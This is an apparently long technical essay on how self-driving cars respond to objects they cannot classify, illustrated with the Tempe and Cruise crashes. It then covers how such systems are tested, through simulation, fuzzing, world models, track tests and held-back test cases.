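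### What a detector loses without context

A person 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away is about 17 pixels high in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (an illustrative figure). At that size a person and a post can look alike, and much of the evidence comes from the surroundings. A car travelling at 45 mph covers that distance in 5 seconds, so an early guess is useful. Despite their results, Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that surroundings can help with small or partly hidden objects.

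Measurements support this to some extent. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced backgrounds with a plain colour, misses rose by an average of 13%. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model InternVL3-9B recognized 82% of small objects in an ordinary benchmark and 64% in the out-of-context one, a much bigger drop than for large objects. GPT-5 lost about 10 percentage points for both sizes, so the drop isn't always bigger for small objects. The wildlife study is evidence against it, since cropping out the background more than halved the naming errors. But people had already drawn boxes around the animals in that study, whereas a car has to find the pedestrian itself.

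Training can reduce this dependence without discarding context. Zlotnikov and colleagues added images with altered contexts to the training set. Every detector trained this way did better on both the altered and the original test images, though the gain was only partial.

Teams can also set different requirements for near and distant objects. The Uber car in Tempe needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits. At that distance a person would be about 40 pixels high in the example camera, so the person's outline provides much more evidence than at 100 metres. A team could require, for example, that moving a clearly visible person away from the crosswalk causes no measurable drop in detection within 60 metres, and accept some drop beyond that.

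## Designing a response to objects that fit no category

Even a detector that does well in all these tests will sometimes encounter an object it wasn't trained to name, such as a mattress sliding off a trailer. The car then has the object's position but no label for it, so its designers must decide in advance how it will respond. Uber's software predicted that an unlabeled object would stay where it was. Other designs base the response on the space the object fills, its recent movement, the fastest it could move, or the software's uncertainty.

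### Marking space as filled

An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the probability that something fills each one. A laser beam that returns from a cell raises the probability, and a beam that passes through lowers it. The car plans its path through cells that are probably empty, so it can avoid a mattress without having a category for mattresses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each return quadruples the odds that a cell is filled and each pass-through halves them. Starting from even odds, three returns give 64 to 1, or about 98%. But after ten pass-throughs the odds are 1 to 1,024, and it takes five returns to bring them back to even. At ten scans a second, that takes half a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres. This simple grid treats the scene as static. Designers can cap the odds so that a cell changes state faster, but the grid then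 reacts to more noise.

Many newer systems train a network to predict the grid and label what fills each cell, so they depend on categories again. *LOC* (2025) shows that a model with a fixed list of categories can assign an unfamiliar object's cells to a known category or mark them as free. Marking them as free is worse because it removes the obstacle from the grid. *LOC* and *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) both propose models that can separate unknown objects from known ones.

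That separation reduces accuracy on the known categories, and *DriveOSS* includes this loss in its scoring. The benchmark relabels lidar points above an anomaly-score threshold as outliers, then measures accuracy on the known categories as well. A lower threshold catches more unknown objects but also mislabels more points on real cars and pedestrians. A planner doesn't need the labels to determine whether the vehicle can drive through a cell.

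### Predicting motion without a category

A basic grid records where an object is but not where it is going. To predict an object's path, software can group nearby lidar points into a cluster, follow the cluster from scan to scan and assume it will keep its current speed and direction. This works the same way for a pushed bicycle and a rolling barrel. The prediction is nearly all the software needs to follow Ladkin's rule of reacting to anything on a collision course.

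The prediction depends on how long the software has watched the object. If two position measurements each have a typical error of 0.2 metres (an illustrative figure), the estimated speed has a typical error of

√2 × 0.2 ÷ time between measurements.

If two position measurements are taken half a second apart, the error in the estimated speed is about 0.57 metres per second, which grows to a position error of 1.7 metres when the software predicts three seconds ahead. If they are taken a full second apart, both errors are half as large. With a short record, a stationary bin can therefore seem to be drifting into the lane. Software that discards the record whenever a label changes may never build one long enough to correct this.

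Clusters also merge and split. A person walking close to a parked van may briefly become part of the van's cluster, which makes the estimated speed jump. Even a perfect speed estimate is little help in predicting that someone standing at the kerb is about to set off.

### Covering everywhere an object could go

Reachable-set prediction uses an object's position and the limits on its speed and acceleration to calculate everywhere it could be at each future moment, without guessing what it will do. The planner then keeps a way to stop before entering any of those places. For example, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) applies the largest and smallest possible inputs to its model of another vehicle, and uses the resulting set to plan a fail-safe trajectory.

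The method becomes expensive when the type of object is unknown, because its top speed is unknown too. Take an object standing beside the road that could enter the car's path at any moment. The car must always be able either to stop in time or to get past first. At a steady speed *v*, a car that brakes at *a* covers its own braking distance in *v* ÷ 2*a* seconds. An object at distance *d* from the path with top speed *u* arrives in *d* ÷ *u* seconds. The highest safe speed is therefore

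*v* = 2 × *a* × *d* ÷ *u*.

For an object 3 metres from the path and braking at 7 m/s², this gives:

| What the object might be | Assumed top speed | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who only walks | 1.5 m/s | 63 mph |
| Someone who may run | 4 m/s | 23 mph |
| A cyclist or a fast animal | 8 m/s | 12 mph |

Brake delay and the length of the car would lower all three speeds. A car that treated every unclassified object as a possible cyclist would pass a rubbish bin at 12 mph.

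Researchers therefore look for ways to shrink the sets. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) calculates the space that other cars could occupy and removes the parts they could reach only by breaking traffic rules, which leaves more room for a safe path. Applied to pedestrians, though, the same step could remove midblock crossings and restore the assumption behind the Tempe crash. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) narrows the sets by conditioning them on a direction, so they depend on that direction being right.

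*Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a model to predict the set of positions an object could occupy and scores that set on two competing measures: how much of the object's actual future movement it covers and how large an area it takes up. The model's predictions are likely to be least reliable for objects unlike those in its training data.

In simulations, planning with reachable sets has avoided collisions, but with drawbacks. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extended reachable sets to obstacles that might be hidden from view. The car avoided every collision in three intersection scenarios and kept moving, but comfort needed more work. In *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024), three connected vehicles crossed an intersection, and two of them collided when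 they relied on each other's earlier plans. With reachable sets, none collided, but one vehicle stopped before the intersection to stay clear of another's set. These few simulated scenes mostly involved known types of traffic, so they provide little evidence about which speed limits to choose for an unknown object.

### Separate braking and slowing down early

An independent emergency braking channel runs beside the main software. It checks whether something solid is about to be in the car's way and can brake regardless of the planner's decision. In Tesla's cars, emergency braking monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

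The benefit of a separate braking channel depends on how independent it is of the main software. Suppose the main software misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the channel misses one in 100 (invented figures). If their misses are unrelated, both miss one in 100,000. If they share a lidar and the channel misses half of what the main software misses, both miss one in 2,000. The channel also has to brake late, because if it braked early for everything ahead, it would stop for every pedestrian who was about to clear the lane.

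Slowing down when uncertainty rises is a milder response. Braking at a constant 7 m/s², a car needs 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 17.5 metres from 35 mph. Slowing down does little good where the hazard is the road itself, as with Waymo's flooded lane. The vehicle also needs a signal that something is uncertain. An anomaly score can provide one, but not when a network gives an unfamiliar object the wrong label with high confidence.

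### How many needless stops to accept

Most unnamed objects are harmless, such as steam, leaves and plastic bags. Suppose that one in 100,000 detections of an unnamed object is a real hazard, and that the filter wrongly reacts to one in 1,000 harmless ones. All the figures in this calculation are invented. In 100,000 detections there is one real hazard and

99,999 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 100

needless brakings. The filter handles 99.9% of harmless objects correctly, yet about 99% of its brakings are needless. If hitting a person is 100 times worse than a needless stop, as in the earlier example of prior belief, this is roughly the break-even point.

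Designers can reduce the number of false reactions by having the system wait until frames or sensors agree. Suppose the system processes ten frames a second, and each false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame. The system recognizes a real hazard in 95% of frames, independently each time. A second sensor also recognizes 95% of real hazards and repeats one in 20 of the first sensor's false alarms. The last column gives the speed at which the car would hit an obstacle if, without the delay, it would have had just enough road to stop from 45 mph.

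| Rule for braking | Needless brakings per real hazard | Real hazards recognized | Added delay | Distance covered at 45 mph | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 100 | 95% | None | 0 m | 0 mph |
| Three frames in a row | 25 | 86% | 0.2 s | 4 m | 17 mph |
| Ten frames in a row | 0.2 | 60% | 0.9 s | 18 m | 36 mph |
| Two sensors agree | 5 | 90% | Up to 0.1 s | Up to 2 m | Up to 12 mph |

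The benefit of waiting for several frames before reacting depends on how errors in those frames are related. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reacting to a harmless object in each frame, and these errors were independent, it would react falsely three frames in a row for only one harmless object in a billion. Teams should use recorded drives to measure whether the errors are independent instead of assuming they are.

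Requiring two sensors to agree seems to offer the best compromise, but the 90% is an average. An obstacle that only one of them can detect will never trigger the brakes, however long it stays in view. Tesla's emergency braking had this weakness at Williston because it required the camera and radar to agree.

The car can brake gently while it waits, whereas Uber's did nothing for one second. Braking at 2 m/s² during the 0.9-second wait in the third row recovers about 6 of the 18 metres. Most false alarms would then slow the car slightly instead of causing an emergency stop.

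### Needless braking on real roads

US investigations suggest that such dips in speed are much less dangerous than hard braking. The Tesla inquiry, which NHTSA closed in June 2026, covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reports. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions, but closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

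Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Losing radar could have allowed more false alarms through, but NHTSA did not draw that conclusion. The agency received only three complaints in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in 2022, though publicity had also affected the number of complaints.

Reports about emergency braking include more crashes. NHTSA investigated about 250,000 Daimler trucks in *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), and 24 of the 347 reports involved a crash and 13 an alleged injury. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. Trucks of the same models with a different braking system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims, so the frequency of false alarms depends partly on the system's design.

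Honda's record on false braking varies between models. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) links 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to possible false braking in the CR-V and Accord. For the Insight and Passport, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists 475 reports, only three of which allege a crash. According to Blank's *Product Update* (2026), a notice to dealers, Honda announced new software in July 2026 for unexpected deceleration in some CR-Vs and Accords.

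These figures don't give the risk per false alarm, because people are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. NHTSA had a better count of braking events for Cruise's robotaxis. Its *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes that Cruise vehicles contributed to, four of which injured a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. That is about one crash per 760 events, but the count includes justified braking.

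A robotaxi has no driver to press the accelerator when it brakes unnecessarily. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles because they might brake hard in situations such as a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk (NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking in new light vehicles sets requirements for both crash avoidance and false activation.

### A fallback that made an injury worse

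On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

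Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis of the collision by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined it with a law firm's report into a single timeline. The main events were:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.7 | The pedestrian stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her reliably |
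| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software no longer had a reliable label for the woman, but it still braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead. It braked 0.53 seconds after she landed, too late to slow the car by more than half a mile per hour before impact.

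Predicting the pedestrian's motion from her tracking history would not have helped, because she was moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her. A reachable set based on how fast people run would not have included the throw either, but it might have slowed the robotaxi, because, as Koopman notes, she could have run back into its lane if she had seen the Nissan coming. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the planner compared each path only with the robotaxi's own.

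Exponent's own calculation suggests that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact completely, and the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted then. Its judgment that a human driver would probably have failed to avoid her is better supported, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

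The car then performed a fallback manoeuvre, meant to bring it to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that, despite the name, the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

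The missing label caused no problem at this stage, because Cruise's software treated any unclassified object as a possible person, but the software got the pedestrian's position wrong. It located the impact using tracking data from just before contact, when the lidar could detect only her raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which triggered a pull-over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in the map's lane edge, the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

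The fallback therefore depended on the tracker correctly locating the struck person and on the map being right. The side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The dragging ended early because her body held back a wheel, which the software registered as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 units of the software and said the updated version would have kept the car where it was. According to the recall filing, the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The filing doesn't explain whether the new software still needs to locate the person correctly. Testers could check by placing a dummy under the car where no lidar can detect it.

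A more general remedy is to keep the car still after any possible collision with a person until someone has checked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. Remote workers connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving.

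A car that waits for a remote worker again relies on a human to be reliable, an assumption that failed at the school bus in Austin. A stopped car can also block traffic or an ambulance. But in its inquiry into Cruise, NHTSA reviewed incidents in which the cars had become immobilized and found no crashes or injuries among them, though it added that the risk depends heavily on where the car stands and whether others can see it. On that evidence, staying put is the better default when a person may be under the car.

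### What each option still assumes

| Option | What it still assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy grid | The object returns a signal, and cells don't change faster than the grid can update | Little information about movement |
| Prediction from observed motion | The tracker follows one object throughout, and the object keeps moving as before | Needs time to observe; noise looks like movement |
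| Reachable sets | The speed limits are right and nothing else pushes the object | Low speeds near anything unknown |
| Independent braking channel | Its errors differ from those of the main software | Brakes late; false alarms can cause rear-end crashes |
| Slowing when uncertain | The software registers its own uncertainty, and a lower speed reduces the danger | Frequent small slowdowns |
| Pulling over | The car knows what is around and beneath it, and the map is right | Can turn a stop into a second accident |
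| Stopping and waiting | The place is safe enough, and the person who checks is right | Blocks the lane |

Combining these options helps less when they depend on the same sensor. If a thin chain returns no laser points, the grid stays empty, the tracker has no cluster to follow, a reachable set has no starting position, and a braking channel that uses the same lidar will miss the chain too. For such an obstacle, adding a camera that can trigger braking on its own helps more than adding another method of processing the lidar data, even though the camera will add false alarms.

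## Testing the whole system on cases nobody specified

A braking channel and a planner can each pass their own tests and still fail when they work together on the road. Whole-system tests run the complete software, or the complete vehicle, through a situation and check what the machine does. These tests aim to find situations the requirements leave out, so the requirements can't be the only source of test cases. Guide words and assumption records provide the first ideas. The methods below, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, turn those ideas into far more cases than a team could write by hand.

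### Adding an object to a recorded drive

Testers take a recording of an uneventful drive, insert a virtual mattress into the camera images and lidar points, and run the current software on the edited recording. The software fails if it plans a path through the mattress or starts to brake too late. An operator with a fleet already has the recordings, so each test needs little more than computing time.

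Unlike a test of the detector alone, this one includes tracking, prediction and planning. But the recording stays the same whatever the software does, so replay tests only the first moments of a response. Suppose the original car drove at 45 mph with another car 30 metres behind it. In the replay, the software brakes at 7 m/s² for the mattress, while the recorded car behind keeps its speed. About three seconds later the two cars overlap, and the test records a rear-end collision that a real driver might have avoided. The camera images are also wrong by then, because they were filmed from a car that didn't slow down.

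A more expensive version inserts virtual objects into the live sensor data of a real, moving car. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared this method with simulation and with real obstacles, using a small model car on indoor tracks. One of the two driving systems tested had separate modules and detected obstacles by lidar, and the other was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The table shows failed runs.

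| System and course | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles in live sensor data | Real car, real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation missed every failure of the modular system and produced five failures of the end-to-end system that didn't happen in reality. When the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so its failures had come from perception. The obstacles were static and the sample was small, but the result supports keeping real sensor data in tests wherever possible.

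### Sweeps and combinations

In a parameter sweep, testers choose a few quantities, set a range for each and run the simulator across those ranges. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this for a car turning right at an intersection while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of her. Of 1,294 randomly sampled cases, 2% were unsafe, and the pattern was too irregular for a few hand-picked tests to reveal.

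The number of cases grows quickly with more attributes. Here are six attributes of a pedestrian test, with four values each:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Place | Crosswalk; midblock from the kerb; midblock from the median; between parked vans |
| Movement | Walks; runs; stops in the lane; turns back |
| Object | None; bicycle; handcart; mattress |
| Light | Daylight; low sun; street-lit night; unlit night |
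| Car's speed | 15, 25, 35 or 45 mph |
| Other traffic | None; car close behind; oncoming car; van in the next lane |

Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each attribute appear at least once with every value of every other attribute. The six attributes form 15 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 240 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 15 of them.

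A standard design covers every pair of values for five such attributes in 16 tests. To include the sixth attribute, testers can number the values of the fifth and sixth attributes 1 to 4 and give both the same number in each of the 16 tests. This leaves out only the 12 pairs in which the two numbers differ. Twelve more tests cover those, so 28 are enough. Software for building test sets can often produce a smaller set.

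Pairwise testing guarantees at least one test in which someone sets off from the median with a bicycle, but the car in that test may be going 15 mph in daylight. Herzberg's crossing combined the median, a bicycle and a speed of about 45 mph. The six attributes have 1,280 such triples of values, and 28 tests can cover at most 560 of them. A well-chosen set of 64 tests covers them all and is still few enough to run easily in simulation. Tests built from the table can't include a value missing from it, such as a person lying in the road.

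One run per case may not be enough, because the same software can behave differently when it repeats a test. A fault that appears in half of all runs has an 87.5% chance of showing up at least once in three runs, but one that appears in a tenth of runs has a 27% chance.

Testers also can't assume that a car which passes a hard case will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight open autopilots, most of which lacked this consistency. For example, a car might brake for a person who steps out 20 metres ahead, but try to get past first when she steps out at 30 metres. A sweep that tests only the hardest cases would miss the failure at 30 metres.

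A test also has to distinguish good driving from reckless driving. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed, so it passes whether it drives well or recklessly. A midblock test has the same flaw if the pedestrian would clear the lane before the car arrived, so the test should require the car to slow down or steer.

### Searching automatically for failures

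A sweep fixes its cases in advance, whereas an automated search uses each result to choose the next case. Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, can work like this for a vehicle:

1. Run a starting case and record how close the car came to a collision.
2. Make a small random change, such as starting the pedestrian half a second later.
3. Keep the change if the car came closer to a collision, and otherwise usually discard it.
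4. Repeat until the car fails or the computing budget runs out.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to control disturbances such as sensor noise and the movements of other road users. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. If one route to a collision needs a pedestrian to stop suddenly (a 1 in 100 event, say) and a sensor to miss her briefly (1 in 10), its probability is 1 in 1,000. The search will favor this route over one with a probability of 1 in a million, so developers learn first about the failures they are most likely to encounter.

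At the University of Michigan, Liu and colleagues made simulated drivers perform dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, then corrected the crash rate for the difference. If a test makes a dangerous cut-in 100 times as frequent, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. The self-driving software Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site in this traffic. Its estimated crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Autoware is open research software, so the figure doesn't apply to commercial robotaxis.

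The laps revealed faults nobody had specified. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

Neither of these is a collision, so a search that scored only collisions could have missed both. The score directs the search, so rewarding near misses won't steer it toward a flooded lane or a closed ramp, where there may be nothing to hit. Testers have to include other failures in the score, such as entering a closed lane, stopping in an intersection or making no progress for a minute.

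Searches can also return failures that result from errors in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians can accelerate to 8 metres per second instantly, a search for collisions will soon return hundreds of versions of the same impossible event. Testers should group failures by cause before counting them.

### Why a search can't find what the simulator leaves out

Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 specified driving skills, two of which involved a pedestrian crossing the road. They graded cases by how hard the car would need to brake and excluded any that required harder braking than has been observed in human drivers. They ran each case three times and counted a single collision as a failure.

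| Where the pedestrian crossed | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |

Autoware would have scored perfectly in a simulator that places pedestrians only at crosswalks. More computing time would not have exposed the failure, because the search could have varied the pedestrian's speed, clothing and timing millions of times without moving her away from a crosswalk. The risk of missing such a failure is greatest when one company builds both the simulator and the driving software, since both may use the same map to determine where pedestrians can appear.

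The 3,500 laps have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues describe the traffic in those laps in terms of vehicles, and every crash they illustrate is between vehicles. The midblock failure came instead from the 33 cases that someone had specified.

Their simulation also left out perception. It gave Autoware the exact state of every object, so the midblock collisions must come from a later stage, such as prediction or planning. This makes the fault easier to locate, but no search in that simulator could find perception failures like the changing labels in Tempe or the one that stopped the modular model car.

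Before starting a search, testers can check for such gaps by drawing several thousand cases from the simulator and plotting where each pedestrian enters the road. If all the points lie on crosswalks, the simulator contains the assumption the testers want to test. The same check works for speeds, carried objects and the labels the software receives.

### Scenes from a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that generates what a vehicle's sensors would register next, given the scene so far and the vehicle's actions. Waymo (2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce camera images and lidar data.

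Engineers can start from a recorded drive, an ordinary dashcam video or a written prompt, then change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic signals, the weather or the behaviour of other road users. The model generates new sensor data as the car moves, which avoids the main problem with replay. Waymo's published scenes include an elephant, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

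This widens the search considerably, because the model can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. But someone still has to request a scene or set the ranges for generating it. Waymo published one example, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, about two months before one of its cars drove into flood water on a faster road. In its account, Waymo doesn't mention floods on faster roads, and a test on a slow street might have missed a fault that depended on the speed limit.

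Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder. Generated water has no measured depth, so testers must decide in advance whether the car should stop, and someone outside the prediction team should make that decision. The lidar data are also uncertain, because the underlying model learned from video and extrapolates an elephant's lidar returns from real lidar recordings of other things.

Waymo's published examples are good evidence that the company can produce such scenes. But Waymo did not publish failure counts or compare generated failures with real ones, so its account doesn't show how many faults the scenes have exposed or how many of those faults would occur on a road.

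### Staged tests on a track

Track tests use the real car, with its own sensors and brakes. A team chooses a few cases from simulation, recreates them with dummies and props, triggers each movement at the right moment and repeats every case several times. Some props can be objects that the software's categories don't cover, such as a mattress on a cord or a cable hung across the lane. Each prop must be soft or mounted on a platform low enough for the car to drive over.

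Fremont and colleagues tested seven of their simulated cases on a track in California. The test car ran Apollo 3.5, and a pulley system moved the pedestrian dummy. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. That is more than two and a half person-hours per run, so a team can't test thousands of cases on a track.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
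|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases, 8 runs) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases, 15 runs) | 1 | 14 |

The simulation was useful for choosing tests, since cases that were unsafe in simulation were far more likely to be unsafe on the track. It was much less reliable about details. In one case that was safe in simulation, with a gap of 5.85 metres, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track. In another, the minimum distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five runs.

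The car hit the dummy in only one run, after the software had failed to detect it for at least a second. A simulator that supplied perfect detections could not have reproduced that collision. The researchers attributed another unsafe run to a prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and the other four to planning, with the car alternating between yielding and going first.

Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a track at about 20 mph. A child dummy crossed away from any crosswalk in five cases, and a dummy car turned across the Tesla's path in five others. The Tesla passed all ten. This is encouraging, but a car that failed one in five of these child crossings would still pass five in a row about a third of the time. The tests also cover only the props and positions the team staged.

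Such comparisons with reality are still scarce. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass or disengagement rates. Many of the others compared images or trajectories, but a more realistic image may not change how the car behaves. Even a small timing error can also turn a pass into a failure when the car barely stops in time.

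In their review, they also caution against treating agreement between two simulators as confirmation, since both may be wrong in the same way. They call for studies that run the same cases in simulation and in reality and publish all four outcomes shown in the table above. Until developers run such studies on their own simulators, passing a simulated test is weak evidence of safety, though a failure is still a good reason to investigate.

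### Separate authors and held-back cases

Situations that designers overlook in the software can also be missing from its tests, so a separate group should write some of the test cases without seeing the design documents or the existing tests. The group can work from the operational design domain (ODD) and the outside sources already used to list assumptions. It should report to someone other than the manager responsible for the release date.

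An independent organization can go further, because the method Liu and colleagues propose treats the car as a black box. On the track, they attached only a positioning device to the Tesla. They also note that there is still no systematic third-party testing programme for automated vehicles, and that companies disclose few details of their own tests.

Outsiders are unlikely to find faults such as the lost tracking history in Uber's software, so a second group should include engineers who know the code but didn't write the part under test. Their task is to make that part fail.

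Held-back cases address a different problem. Each time developers fix a failure and rerun the same tests, the software becomes better suited to those tests, though not necessarily to the road. The image classifier retrained on unusual poses showed this effect. To measure it, a team can follow these steps:

1. Sort the cases into families that test the same assumption, such as "the person is pushing something".
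2. Reserve whole families at random, perhaps one in five, and store them where the developers have no access.
3. Run the reserved cases only when a release is ready, and give the developers the overall score.
4. If the release fails, reveal the failed cases so that the developers can fix them.
5. Move the families of the revealed cases into the ordinary test set and write new ones to replace them.

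Reserving whole families of similar cases matters because a person pushing a handcart is nearly the same test as one pushing a bicycle. If developers have already practised on the bicycle, the handcart no longer tests whether the software can handle something new. Suppose, for illustration, that a release passes 97% of the ordinary cases but 70% of equally difficult reserved ones. The gap suggests that the developers fixed particular cases without correcting the assumptions that caused the failures.

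Randomization offers some of the same protection with less effort. Liu and colleagues changed the traffic on every lap, partly so that nobody could tune a car to the test. But random variation stays within the simulator's ranges, while a reserved family can include cases outside them.

### Whether a test has to be realistic

Li and colleagues argue that many methods for generating critical tests produce situations no car could handle, such as a vehicle cutting in too close for any brakes to help. A failure there leads to what they call a false rejection and can also send engineers after a fault that doesn't exist. Keeping tests realistic also makes practical sense, since most recorded crashes of autonomous vehicles happened in ordinary conditions and test budgets are limited.

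Waymo, by contrast, says that simulating "the 'impossible'" prepares its software for some of the rarest and most complex situations before they happen.

Much of this disagreement disappears if testers separate improbable events from unmanageable ones. A person in a dinosaur costume on a crosswalk is improbable but easy to handle, because the car only has to stop. A vehicle cutting in two metres ahead is more common and may be impossible to avoid. Testers can check the second property with a calculation. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car must brake at

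*v*² ÷ (2 × *d*).

A vehicle travelling at 25 mph must brake at about 3.1 m/s² to stop for a person who steps out 20 metres ahead. If the person steps out 8 metres ahead, it must brake at 7.8 m/s². With a braking limit of 7 m/s², even perfect software would fail that test.

Even this filter takes the car's speed at the start of the case as given. If the person came out from between parked vans, a careful driver might already have slowed to 15 mph and could have stopped by braking at about 2.8 m/s². Discarding the case as impossible would hide that the car was going too fast. Testers should therefore start such cases earlier, while the car still has time to slow down.

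Limiting tests to realistic cases is also risky when designers decide what is realistic. Li and colleagues test only normal operating conditions, in which other road users obey the traffic rules and the road has no temporary construction sites. They acknowledge that other conditions need other techniques. But a company that tested only within those limits would have excluded Herzberg's crossing and the freeway closures that Waymo's cars drove into.

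An implausible prop can expose a fault that also affects plausible cases. If a car fails to stop for a person in a dinosaur costume, testers can try a person carrying a mattress, then one in a bulky raincoat. If the car still fails to stop, the developers have a real problem to fix. If it stops for both, they can give the original failure a low priority. Unrealistic tests are therefore useful for finding faults, but not for estimating how often a fault will matter, which depends on how often the triggering conditions occur on real roads.

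## Estimating what remains unseen and watching for it in service

Testers have to use data from ordinary driving to estimate how often a fault will matter, because they choose the cases they run in a simulator or on a track. From that data, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of a failure that hasn't happened yet. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind nobody has logged.

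### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of a certain failure each time it drives a route. The chance of no failure in *n* independent passes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*),

which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If *n* passes produce no failure, *p* is therefore below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 50,000 passes, about as many as Uber's cars had made of the Tempe route, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 6 per 100,000. A car failing at that rate would fail about three times in the next 50,000 passes.

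The bound is much weaker for a situation that arises on only a few of those passes. Suppose someone crossed midblock in front of the car on 200 of them, and the car responded correctly each time. The bound for midblock crossings is then 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, which is 250 times the bound for all passes. Teams should count encounters with the condition they are worried about, not miles or passes.

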